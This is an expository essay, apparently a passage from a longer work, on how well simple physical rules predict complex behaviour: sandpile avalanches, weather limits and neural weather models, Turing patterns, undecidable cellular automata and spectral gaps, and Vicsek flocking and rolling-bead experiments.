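Bak and colleagues started with piles that were far too steep, let them settle, and then disturbed one site at a time. On 50-by-50 grids, the number of avalanches of size s fell roughly as 1/s, so avalanches ten times as large were about a tenth as common. This relationship is called a power law, and it means avalanches have no typical size. The model also produced slow, irregular noise like that in resistors, in the flow of the Nile and in the light of stars. Bak and colleagues suggested that the noise in all these systems has the same cause, and that the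 details of the local rule hardly matter.

Physicists soon tested the idea on real grains. Jaeger, Liu and Nagel (1989), in *Relaxation at the angle of repose*, partly filled a half-cylinder, 8 cm wide and 5 cm in radius, with glass beads about half a millimetre across. They tilted it by 1.3 degrees a minute and used a capacitor that could register a few beads at a time to detect those falling over the edge. In other runs they sprinkled beads onto a pile in an open box, or used rough grains of aluminium oxide. Avalanches came at nearly regular intervals, about two minutes apart at that tilt rate, and almost every one involved the whole surface. The pile stayed still until its slope was about 2.6 degrees above the angle of repose of 26 degrees, and then slid back to that angle. For aluminium oxide the difference was 5 degrees.

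In 1990 Held and colleagues reported results that looked more favourable to the model. They dropped grains one by one onto the top of a pile on a digital scale, which recorded the weight of each avalanche. Piles with a radius below about 30 grain diameters had avalanches of widely varying sizes, much as the model predicts, but larger piles had big, regular ones. The smaller piles were probably not a fair test. Raising the slope of a pile of glass beads 30 beads in radius from 26 to 28.6 degrees lifts the top by less than two beads, so the pile can't clearly show two separate angles. Small avalanches in large piles can still follow a power law, but the big, regular ones carry away most of the sand.

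The model leaves out inertia. A unit that topples moves to the next site and stops there, whereas a real grain keeps rolling and knocks others loose. *Emergence and complexity in theoretical models of self-organized criticality* (2017) explains that a large avalanche scours the surface and leaves the slope below the critical angle. The pile must build up again before the next large one, which makes the avalanches regular. Jaeger and colleagues pointed to a related effect that Osborne Reynolds described in 1885. Packed grains have to rise over the ones beneath them before they can slide, so an avalanche starts at a steeper angle than the one at which it stops. When they shook the pile gently, the gap between the two angles disappeared, but the pile still did not become critical.

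If inertia is the problem, grains that lose their energy quickly should behave more like the model. Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and colleagues (1996), in *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice*, tested this by slowly feeding rice into a narrow gap between two plates. Avalanche sizes followed a power law for long grains, which have more friction and roll less, but not for rounder ones. *Long-range effects in granular avalanching* reports that the rounder grains' avalanche sizes followed a stretched exponential, so very large avalanches were much rarer than a power law would allow. Frette and colleagues concluded that self-organized criticality is less universal than Bak and colleagues had supposed, because it depends on how the grains lose energy.

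The rice experiment therefore confirmed the model's main idea and showed its limits. Experimenters have found similar power laws in magnets, where the boundaries between magnetic regions move in jumps. But *Studying Self-Organized Criticality with Exactly Solved Models* calls the 1987 model "not a very good model" of sand. Universality allows theorists to ignore many details of the local rule, but experiments were needed to show that they can't ignore inertia.

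### Two weeks of weather

The atmosphere obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and the laws of heat and moisture, which forecasters know well. But it is chaotic, so how far ahead they can forecast depends on how fast small errors grow. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar limit of about two weeks to an extrapolation from this figure. With a fixed doubling time, however, there is no absolute limit, because each halving of the error in the starting state adds five days to the forecast range.

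Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is one. An error in a small eddy makes that eddy unpredictable in roughly the time the eddy takes to turn over, and then spreads to eddies twice as wide. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz considered, an eddy half as wide turns over in about 0.63 of the time (2 to the power −2/3). Suppose that the last step, to the largest eddies, takes five days. The time for an error to climb from infinitely small eddies to the largest is then

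5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days.

Better instruments can't extend the forecast beyond this limit. If instruments track every eddy down to an eighth the width of the largest, the forecast lasts about 10.1 days. Making them eight times finer adds 2.5 days, and another factor of eight adds only 0.6. Lorenz's own calculation gave forecast limits of about an hour for single clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest motions.

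The argument depends on small eddies turning over faster than large ones. If all eddies took the same time to turn over, each factor of eight would add the same number of days. Vonich and Hakim also note that Lorenz's model left out important processes, such as the growth of storms from temperature contrasts, as Lorenz later acknowledged. More complete models still give similar limits. In one study, cutting today's starting errors tenfold extended forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In others, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

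Machine-learned weather models have provided a new test. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned from decades of reconstructed past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. It makes longer forecasts by running repeatedly on its own output. For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim searched for the starting state whose forecast best matched the weather that followed. This reduced the error after ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of these times, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather, and the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

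This is about twice Lorenz's limit, but the rollouts are not forecasts, because the search used the weather it was trying to match. Each starting state contained around ten million adjustable numbers, and small adjustments grow in a chaotic model, so the search could steer the rollout towards a known outcome. Some of the adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another network, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

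Their later work makes the result even harder to interpret. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's internal weights instead. This improved the match about as much as adjusting the starting state had, so a better match isn't enough to tell which of the two contained the error. They then allowed a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two networks' improvements from 64% to 10%, so the remaining changes are more likely to be real corrections to the weather data.

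Such networks also lack the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz's argument depends on. In physics-based models, the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that small errors in the networks it examined grew only as slowly as large ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four recent models. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the networks may be right, and that small errors in the real atmosphere affect the large-scale flow only weakly.

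An experiment by Hassanzadeh and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. They used a simple set of equations, also by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones and small errors are known to grow rapidly. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but did not reproduce the rapid error growth. Networks given the full data reproduced it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. A network's good forecasts are therefore no evidence that its slow error growth matches the real system. Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. The version with 24-hour steps is skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps has faster error growth and is skilful for only 2.0 days.

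The likely cause is coarse-graining. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so a network can learn their usual effect on the large scales without having to track their errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past. A physics-based model run in reverse breaks down quickly, because friction then amplifies motion instead of damping it, and tiny errors grow rapidly. The exact limit for real forecasts of the large-scale flow is unknown, but the best estimate is still about two weeks.

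### A pattern predicted 38 years early

Alan Turing wanted to know how a nearly uniform embryo could develop stripes or spots. In 1952 he predicted that two chemicals could form such patterns just by reacting and diffusing, long before anyone had produced them this way in a laboratory. This was surprising because diffusion normally evens out differences in concentration.

One of the chemicals, the activator, promotes the production of both. The other, the inhibitor, suppresses the activator. If a little extra activator appears somewhere by chance, it produces more of both chemicals there. If the inhibitor diffuses much faster than the activator, most of it spreads into the surroundings, so the activator keeps building up where it started but can't build up nearby. Another spot can form only farther away, where there is less inhibitor, and this spacing creates a regular pattern.

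A simple example shows how much faster the inhibitor has to be. Let u and v be small departures of the activator and inhibitor from their uniform levels. Without diffusion, let u change at the rate u − v and v at the rate 3u − 2v. Any disturbance then dies away, so a well-stirred mixture stays uniform. Now let both diffuse, the activator at rate 1 and the inhibitor at rate D. A ripple of wavelength L, with k = 2π/L, grows if

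1 − (D − 2)k² + Dk⁴ < 0.

If the two diffuse equally fast (D = 1), the left side is 1 + k² + k⁴, which is never negative, so no pattern forms. The condition can hold only if D is above 4 + 2√3, or about 7.5. With D = 10, ripples grow if their wavelength is between about 8 and 16, in units set by the activator's diffusion. The rules therefore predict a threshold and the approximate spacing of the pattern, but not where each spot will be, which depends on the initial disturbance.

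Castets and colleagues in Bordeaux produced such a pattern in 1990. They supplied chlorite, iodide and malonic acid from opposite sides of a strip of gel, which kept the liquid from flowing, and saw rows of stationary spots about 0.2 mm apart. One reason for the long delay is that small molecules diffuse through water at similar speeds, so the inhibitor is rarely fast enough. The Bordeaux group met Turing's condition partly by luck. They had added starch to make the pattern visible, and István Lengyel and Irving Epstein later showed that it also slowed the activator by binding to the iodine compounds in it.

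### Telling the failures apart

The sandpile model lacked a variable. When a model lacks a variable, even its statistical predictions can be wrong, and knowing the starting state better doesn't help. Even if Jaeger and colleagues had measured the height of every bead in their drum, the model would still have predicted avalanches of all sizes. Varying the grains did help. Frette and colleagues did this and found that the prediction held for one shape and failed for another.

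In weather forecasting the difficulty is sensitivity to the starting state. A good model keeps producing realistic storms and seasons long after it has lost track of the actual weather, so its statistics remain useful when its exact predictions don't. Better measurements help, though less and less if Lorenz was right. (Some rules have outcomes that no general method can work out in advance, even from a perfectly known start, but the two-week limit doesn't depend on this.)

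The physical rules implied superconductivity and the fractional quantum Hall effect, but nobody had thought to ask whether such effects would occur, so their discovery contradicted no prediction. Turing did ask this kind of question about chemicals. He took a state that seemed stable and checked whether some small disturbance would grow. The same check works for a metal. In 1956, 45 years after superconductivity was discovered, Cooper showed that even a very weak attraction between a metal's electrons makes their ordinary state unstable, so that they form pairs.

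## Are there simple rules whose outcome cannot be worked out in advance?

For some simple rules, no method can answer every question about what happens in the long run. Mathematicians have proved this for the Game of Life, for an even simpler rule on a single row of cells, and for idealised magnets. The proofs apply only when the size of the system or the running time has no limit. Other rules have no known shortcut, though nobody has proved that none exists. Even when no method can answer every question about a rule, some large-scale features of its behaviour can be easy to predict.

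### Two rules worked by hand

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. The simplest cellular automata have a single row of cells, each dead (0) or live (1), and a cell's next state depends only on the current states of the cell and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who began studying these automata in the early 1980s, numbered the rules from 0 to 255.

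Under Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. Rule 30 is slightly more complicated. If the left neighbour is dead, the cell will be live if it or its right neighbour is live now. If the left neighbour is live, the cell will be live only if it and its right neighbour are both dead now. Starting from one live cell in an endless row of dead ones, the two rules give:

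| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

The Rule 90 pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd entries marked. Each entry in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, and the sum is odd if exactly one of them is odd, just as Rule 90 makes a cell live if exactly one of its two neighbours was live. Counting from zero, row 3 of the triangle is 1, 3, 3, 1, so step 3 has four live cells, with dead cells between them. Row 4 is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, so only the two end cells are live.

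This gives a shortcut, because entry k of row t is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of t. For example, at step 1000, t is 1111101000 in binary, so entry 8 (binary 1000) is odd and its cell is live, while entry 4 (binary 100) is even and its cell is dead. Comparing ten digits replaces about a million cell updates. The same rule gives 2⁶ = 64 live cells at step 1000, because k can have either a 0 or a 1 in each of the six places where t has a 1, and must have a 0 everywhere else.

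Nobody has found anything similar for Rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the pattern's centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether 0 and 1 are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes work at least proportional to n. The first billion cells do not repeat, and 500,025,038 of them are 1, a count that a billion fair coin tosses could plausibly give. Wolfram also found no pattern using statistical tests and neural networks.

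Rule 150 has a shortcut, although its formula differs from Rule 30's by only one term. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, Rule 30 sets the new centre cell to 1 when p + q + r + qr is odd and to 0 when it is even. Rule 150 does the same without the qr term. In the column next to the centre, Rule 150's value at step n depends only on whether the number of zeros at the end of n in binary is odd or even. A machine with a few internal states could compute this value by reading the digits of n. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine of this kind, reading from the last digit to the first, would need at least 8,191 states to produce the centre column of Rule 30, which excludes only the simplest shortcuts.

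### Irreducible and undecidable

Wolfram suspects that Rule 30 is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find its state after n steps with much less work than running it. This has not been proved, and it is notoriously hard to prove that no faster method exists. If he is right, Rule 30 is slow to predict, but running it for a million steps still gives the millionth row.

Undecidability is a different obstacle, and mathematicians have proved that it exists. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single method gives the right answer in finite time for every case. Such questions typically ask whether something will ever happen. Running the system long enough will show the event if it does happen, but an event that hasn't happened after a billion steps may still happen later.

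The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if p stops, and stops if p runs forever. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

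To extend this result to a cellular automaton, one has to show that the automaton can run any program. In the Game of Life, streams of gliders can represent 0s and 1s, and collisions between them can perform logical operations. Any program can therefore be turned into a starting pattern in which a glider reaches a certain cell if and only if the program stops. A method for determining, for every starting pattern, whether a given cell will ever come alive would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

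Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that Rule 110 can also run any program. Under this rule, a dead cell comes alive if its right neighbour is live, and a live cell dies only if both its neighbours are live. Small patterns travel along a regular background, and Cook found collisions between them that carry out the steps of a simple programming system, which removes symbols from the front of a list and adds others at the end. The starting row has to contain patterns that repeat forever in both directions.

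Castronuovo, Dennunzio and Margara (2026) point out in *Computing Functions Through the Orbits of Dynamical Systems* that the program is encoded in the starting state. The undecidability therefore applies to the set of all possible starting states, and a particular one, such as a single live cell, isn't necessarily hard to predict.

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 can run any program, but Castronuovo and colleagues found that it can compute a wide range of functions. They left a few cells of a simple starting row undetermined, so that each later cell became a function of those cells. With five undetermined cells, all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible functions appeared somewhere in the pattern. Under Rule 90, at most 64 could appear, because that rule only adds cell values.

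Rules that are trivial on their own can also form a universal computer when combined. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) assigned three such rules to the cells of a row in a repeating order, and the row as a whole reproduced Rule 110. None of the three rules distinguishes left from right, although Rule 110 does. Random starts settled into this behaviour more than 90% of the time. Knowing how each kind of part behaves among its own kind is therefore not enough to predict how a mixed group will behave.

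### Magnets, quantum materials and protocols

A magnet at absolute zero settles into the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) designed small blocks of Ising atoms in which this arrangement performs a logical operation. The atoms on one edge represent the input, and those on the opposite edge take the values of the output. In an infinite grid of these blocks, each row of blocks represents one time step of a cellular automaton, and an external magnetic field on the first row sets the starting state.

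Gu and colleagues then added "magnifier" blocks. In each block, almost all the atoms point up or almost all point down, depending on the state of one cell. The magnetisation of the whole grid now depends on the share of live cells over all time. If the automaton can run any program, no method can work out this share in every case, so the same is true of the magnetisation. Even an average over many parts can therefore be undecidable, although averaging often makes prediction easier.

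The proof by Gu and colleagues rules out any general method for calculating the magnetisation of every such grid. A law that allowed this calculation would be such a method, even if physicists had discovered it by experiment, so no such law exists at either the atomic or the macroscopic level. The proof therefore doesn't quite support Gu and colleagues' own conclusion, which was that no macroscopic law for such quantities can follow from the interactions between the atoms. They took that conclusion as support for Anderson's view that more is different.

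Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved a similar result for quantum materials in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift a material from its lowest energy state to the next one, and a quantum phase transition occurs where it vanishes. They considered an infinite square grid in which all particles interact with their nearest neighbours in the same way, and encoded a program's input in the digits of one of the numbers that describe the interaction. The lowest energy state contains records of the program's run, in squares of ever larger sizes, and each record in which the program stops adds a little energy. The material has a gap of at least 1, in the units of the model, if the program stops, and no gap if it never stops.

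A 2018 paper, *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension*, extended the result to chains of particles. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) adds that an algorithm can produce upper bounds that get ever closer to the true gap, but no algorithm can do the same with lower bounds. A computer will therefore eventually confirm that a gap of zero is smaller than 1, but no general method can confirm that a gap exists whenever there is one.

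*Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) mentions the objection that real materials are finite, and a computer can calculate the gap of any finite system. Physicists still have good reasons to study the infinite case. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) explains that a strict phase transition occurs only in an infinite system, and that a large magnet comes very close to having one. Finite calculations are also limited in practice. No formula can always give a size large enough to reveal whether the infinite system has a gap, because computing the gap at that size would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In some of these materials, a trend over small sizes can therefore reverse at a size that nobody could have known in advance.

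Engineers face the same problem when they want to guarantee that a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, works for any number of participants. For a fixed number, a program can often check every state the system can reach. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no general method can do this for all numbers at once. For any program, one can design a system that, with n participants, runs the program for n steps and raises an alarm if the program stops by then. No alarm is raised for any n exactly if the program never stops. Checking every n up to a million would miss a program that stops at step 1,000,001. Ichiro Suzuki showed in 1988 that there is still no general method even when the participants are identical and arranged in a ring.

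Simpler protocols can avoid this problem. In 1995 Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi studied rings whose participants pass round a token that carries no information. They proved that for a requirement about pairs, such as that no two participants ever use the same printer at once, checking rings of up to four participants is enough to cover all larger ones. A designer can therefore choose a protocol partly because it can be verified.

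### Predicting the pattern without the cells

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, objected that physicists seldom need every detail. They tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules, much as in renormalization but without approximations. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, sorted the possible blocks into fewer types, and looked for a new rule that predicts the blocks' types N steps later from their current types. The new rule had to be right for every starting row.

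Under Rule 146, a cell is live at the next step if it and both its neighbours are live now (111), or if it is dead and exactly one neighbour is live (100 or 001). The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as live only if all three of its cells were live.

This can be checked by hand. Neighbouring cells share two of the three cells that determine their next states. If a cell comes alive from 100, the combination for the cell to its right starts with 00, so that cell can come alive only from 001. The combination for the next cell is then 010 or 011, and both leave it dead. So 100 and 001 produce at most two live cells in a row. In a run of three, every cell must come from 111, which requires five live cells in a row one step earlier, seven the step before and nine the step before that. A block is therefore live after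 three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks are live now. The blocks thus follow Rule 128, one of the simplest rules, under which every live region shrinks steadily from both ends.

The detail that this leaves out does affect the future. Changing one cell of Rule 146 can alter the fine pattern without limit, but if the change leaves the initial block types the same, it never affects the blocks. However, the prediction contains little information. From a random start with half the cells live, a block is live with probability 1/8 initially, 1/512 after three steps and 1/32,768 after six. The prediction is soon only that almost no runs of live cells remain, while the fine pattern stays as busy as before.

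Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 they could not coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and negatives. They did not know whether coarse-graining these rules is impossible or only requires larger blocks than their computers could search.

The successes include Rule 110, even though it can run any program and is therefore undecidable. The sequence 01010 can occur in its starting row but never afterwards. If a block of five cells counts as live only when it matches this sequence, every block is guaranteed to be dead after the starting row, but this result is trivial.

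Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, simplified an automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik that has 14 states per cell and can imitate any other automaton. By grouping cells in pairs, they reduced it to a four-state rule in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version correctly shows three kinds of lasting structure but omits everything that happens between them. However, Albert and Culik's design leaves part of the rule open, and the reduction depends on Israeli and Goldenfeld's choice that a cell keeps its state in those cases.

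They also gave a reason to expect coarse-graining to work often. With blocks of two cells, it worked for about a third of the 256 rules, but for only one in 16 million randomly chosen rules with four states per cell. A rule for blocks of two also has four states, but it is far from random because it is determined by the short rule for single cells. They conjectured that almost every automaton has a coarse-grained version if the blocks are large enough. However, much of their evidence comes from versions based on sequences that never appear after the start, as in Rule 110, and these versions exist for nearly all rules but predict almost nothing of interest.

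### Particular rules and finite sizes

The undecidability theorems rule out a method that works in every case, but predictions may still be possible for a particular rule, a finite system or a well-chosen macroscopic variable. Predictability also depends heavily on the question. Some questions about Rule 110's future are undecidable, but one about the pattern 01010 is easy to answer.

Every such question is decidable for a finite automaton. A ring of n cells has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself. One can run it until it does, but this may take too long to be useful. For Rule 30 on small rings, Wolfram found that the time before the pattern repeats grows roughly as 2^(0.63n). That is about 40 million steps for 40 cells and, if the trend continues, about 9 × 10¹⁸ for 100.

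Some permanent features of a single rule's behaviour can also be proved. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, showed that if Rule 30 starts with any finite number of live cells (at least one), no column ever settles permanently on 0 or 1. The proof uses the fact that a cell's current state, its next state and its right neighbour together determine its left neighbour. If the centre column is always 0, the right half of the starting row therefore determines the whole left half. If the nearest live cell on the right is m places away, there must be a live cell on the left at every odd distance beyond m, so the starting row must contain infinitely many live cells. Under Rule 90, by contrast, starting with just two live cells, one on each side of a dead cell, keeps the centre dead for ever. Condrey's result does not settle whether the centre column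 of Rule 30 could start repeating a longer sequence.

Some statistics can also be calculated exactly. If a fair coin toss decides each cell of the starting row, every later cell of Rule 30 is live with probability exactly one half. A cell's value after t steps is that of the starting cell t places to its left, either kept or flipped depending only on starting cells to the right of that one. That starting cell's toss is independent of the others, so the later cell is equally likely to be live or dead. The argument needs a random starting row, so it doesn't settle Wolfram's question about a single live cell.

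## Do lifeless particles that propel themselves flock as theory says?

Lifeless particles that propel themselves do flock, and theorists predicted large flat flocks and the sound waves in them well before experimenters observed those waves. But the theory's first numerical predictions and the first account of how flocking begins were wrong, and for years simulations were too small to reveal either mistake. A self-propelled particle keeps taking in energy and turning it into motion. Physicists call a collection of such particles active matter, and the standard theory of gases and magnets in equilibrium does not cover it.

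### The Vicsek model

The simplest model of flocking has a single local rule. In *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (1995), Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues scattered particles over a square whose opposite edges join up, all moving at the same constant speed v. At each step, a particle takes the average direction of all particles within a distance of 1, including itself, and adds a random angle of up to η/2 either way. The average is calculated by adding velocity vectors, so headings of 350° and 10° average to 0°, not 180°.

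The order parameter is the magnitude of the particles' average velocity divided by v. It is 1 if all particles move the same way, and about 0.01 for 10,000 particles with random directions. As Vicsek and colleagues lowered the noise η, the order parameter began to rise at a threshold η_c, roughly as (η_c − η)^0.45. They concluded that the transition is continuous, like a magnet's. The power law held over a wider range in larger boxes, the largest of which was 50 wide and contained 10,000 particles, and they wrote that only "an extremely unusual crossover" could change this trend.

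The result changed in larger boxes. *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* (Grégoire and Chaté, 2004) reported that the order parameter jumps. Near the threshold it switched between a low value and a high one and spent little time in between. *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* (Chaté, Ginelli and colleagues, 2007) found that at a density of 2 and a speed of 0.5 the jump appears only in boxes wider than about 128, the largest width in the early studies. A box of that width holds some 33,000 particles.

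The jump comes from dense bands of particles that travel together through a disordered background. Particles align better where the density rises by chance, and the dense patch then moves together and collects other particles in its path. If the box is narrower than a typical band, bands cannot form and order increases smoothly.

*Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) instead reports a continuous transition, with up to 131,044 particles. At the density used, 4, the largest box was 181 wide, and the particles moved only 0.1 per step. This is weak evidence, because Chaté and colleagues had found that the width needed to reveal the jump rises steeply at low speeds and, for this kind of noise, at high densities. They saw the jump at speeds down to about 0.05, below which the simulations took too much computing time.

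### Why a flat flock can stay in order

It was surprising that the model had an ordered state at all. At speed zero it becomes a flat magnet whose atoms can point in any direction in the plane, and such a magnet has no long-range order at any temperature above zero. To see why, suppose the atoms turn gradually through half a circle over a distance L. Neighbours then differ by an angle of π/L, and each pair costs an energy proportional to the square of that angle. An area of L by L contains about L² pairs, so the total cost is about the same for every L, and heat can twist the magnet over any distance. In three dimensions there are about L³ pairs. The cost then grows with L, and order can survive. (The Ising magnet on a square grid can order because its atoms have only two directions and can't turn gradually.)

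In 1995 Tu and Toner, in *How birds fly together*, explained how motion changes this. They treated the flock as a fluid with a density and a velocity at every point, and based their equations on symmetry instead of deriving them from the Vicsek rule. According to *Soft Active Matter* (2012), other physicists later derived the equations from the rule by coarse-graining, which gave values for nearly all the coefficients.

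The crucial term, which a magnet lacks, describes how the flow carries the pattern of velocities along. Each particle interacts only with those nearby, but its neighbours change, so particles that start far apart can influence each other later. A particle that heads slightly off course also drifts sideways and meets new neighbours, which spreads its error over many more of them. *Flocks, herds, and schools* describes this as a kind of negative feedback, because fluctuations in direction improve the mixing that suppresses them.

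In the theory, the typical fluctuation in direction over a distance L is proportional to L^χ. If χ is negative, fluctuations shrink with distance and the flock keeps a common direction however large it is. Without motion, χ is 1 − d/2 in d dimensions, which is zero in two dimensions, just high enough to destroy order. With motion included, Tu and Toner obtained χ = (3 − 2d)/5. This is −0.2 in two dimensions, so fluctuations over 1,000 times the distance are about a quarter as large.

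They believed that this value and two other exponents were exact in two dimensions. In 2012 Toner realised that they had left out terms that could matter. Mahault, Ginelli and Chaté (2019), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Toner and Tu Theory of Polar Flocks*, then measured the exponents in simulations of the Vicsek model with millions to billions of particles:

| Exponent | Theory, 2D | Measured, 2D | Theory, 3D | Measured, 3D |
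|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuations in direction (χ) | −0.20 | −0.31 | −0.60 | about −0.62 |
| Distance along the flock against distance across it | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | about 1 |
| Lifetime of sound waves against their wavelength | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.60 | about 1.77 |
| Variance of the particle count against its mean | 1.60 | 1.67 | 1.53 | 1.59 |

The measured χ is still negative, so the order persists. The theory's largest error is in the second row. It predicted that fluctuations would spread very differently along the flock and across it, but on large scales there is almost no difference.

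The last row describes giant number fluctuations. In an ordinary gas, the variance of the number of particles in a region is proportional to the mean, so a region with 100 times as many particles has a standard deviation 10 times as large. In a flat flock, the same increase in particles makes the standard deviation nearly 50 times as large. Many earlier tests had measured only these number fluctuations. The predicted exponent for them is close to the true one, so the tests could not show that the other predicted exponents were wrong.

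Mahault and colleagues found that, in two dimensions, the behaviour along the flock changes at a scale of about 100 interaction distances, comparable to the size of most earlier simulations. The jump in the Vicsek model also appeared at about that size. Results that look stable over a range of sizes can therefore still change in a larger system. Predicting a very large group requires finding the size of the structures that form in it, such as the width of a band, and simulating a system much larger than that. A small simulation can still predict the behaviour of an equally small group well.

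Theorists have been unable to replace the simulations with exact results. In *The inconvenient truth about flocks*, Chen, Jentsch, Toner and colleagues (2025) showed that several recent claims of exact exponents are wrong. They could not derive an exact relation between the exponents for flocks with a fixed number of particles, as in the Vicsek model. Without such a relation, there is no analytic argument that a two-dimensional flock keeps its order, so the evidence that it does is numerical.

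They did better with flocks whose particles keep appearing and disappearing, which keeps the density nearly constant. One exact relation for these flocks is that χ equals the exponent in the table's second row minus 1. The 1995 values don't satisfy it, since 0.6 − 1 is −0.4, not −0.2. Chen and colleagues think these flocks very likely stay ordered despite small fluctuations. However, their calculation leaves out defects, which are points around which the direction of motion turns through a full circle. Some simulations suggest that defects always destroy these flocks eventually.

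### Rolling beads

In the Vicsek model, the alignment rule is an assumption. Bricard, Caussin and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of macroscopic directed motion in populations of motile colloids*, built particles whose local rule they could derive from physics. They put plastic beads about 5 micrometres across into a slightly conducting oil between two glass plates and applied an electric field, which made charge gather on each bead's surface. If a bead turns slightly by chance, the charge turns with it, and above a critical field strength the field pushes the bead further round. The bead keeps spinning and rolls along the lower plate in a random direction at about a millimetre per second.

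A rolling bead drags oil with it, and other beads tend to turn and roll with the flow. The beads' electric fields also make them repel each other. Bricard and colleagues calculated both effects and then assumed, as Boltzmann did for gases, that the positions and directions of different beads are uncorrelated. Measurements of the beads' positions supported this. If the beads cover a share φ of the surface, a small common drift grows when

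αφ > τD,

where α is the strength of alignment, D is the rate at which beads turn at random, and τ is the time that charge takes to settle on a bead. The theory thus predicts a phase transition at a coverage of τD/α.

They tested this with millions of beads on a miniature racetrack. When the beads covered less than 0.3% of the surface, they rolled in all directions. Above 0.3%, a dense band formed and travelled round the track, as in the large Vicsek simulations, and above about 2% all the beads moved as a uniform flock. At 0.3% the average distance between beads is about 16 bead widths, so they align without colliding.

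The threshold stayed the same when a stronger field made the beads roll faster. According to the theory, this is because a faster bead creates a stronger flow but also turns less readily in a given flow, and the two effects cancel. The theory also predicted that a uniform flock becomes stable at about 10 times the threshold coverage, where repulsion stops beads from bunching up. In the experiment, this happened at about 7 times the threshold. The theory did not fully predict the 0.3% threshold, because Bricard and colleagues derived every coefficient except D.

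They also found no giant number fluctuations, and calculated that long-range flows in the oil suppress them. But Geyer, Morin and Bartolo (2018), in *Sounds and hydrodynamics of polar active fluids*, used the same kind of beads and found giant fluctuations in all their experiments. Bartolo worked on both studies. A derivation from known forces can still involve choices about which effects to keep, and this one agreed with a measurement that later experiments did not confirm.

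Lifeless particles can also align without fluid flow. In *Flocking at a distance in active granular matter* (2014), Kumar and colleagues placed tapered rods among small beads on a vibrating surface. The vibration propels each rod in the direction it points, but not the spherical beads, which have no preferred direction. A few rods were enough to form a flock if the beads were packed densely enough.

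### Sound in a flock

Geyer and colleagues mainly wanted to test a prediction of Toner–Tu theory that seems odd for such particles. Ordinary sound depends on inertia, which carries a compressed region past its resting state. The rolling beads have practically no inertia, yet the theory predicts that waves of density and direction pass through the flock. If a wave travels at an angle θ to a flock moving at speed u, its speed c has two possible values:

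2c = (1 + λ)u cos θ ± √[(λ − 1)²u² cos²θ + 4σρ sin²θ].

Here ρ is the share of the surface that the beads cover, σ measures how strongly crowding pushes them apart, and λ measures how fast the flow carries a change of direction. λ would be 1 in an ordinary fluid, which conserves momentum. The formula gives wave speeds of u and λu along the flock's direction of motion, and √(σρ) both ways at right angles to it.

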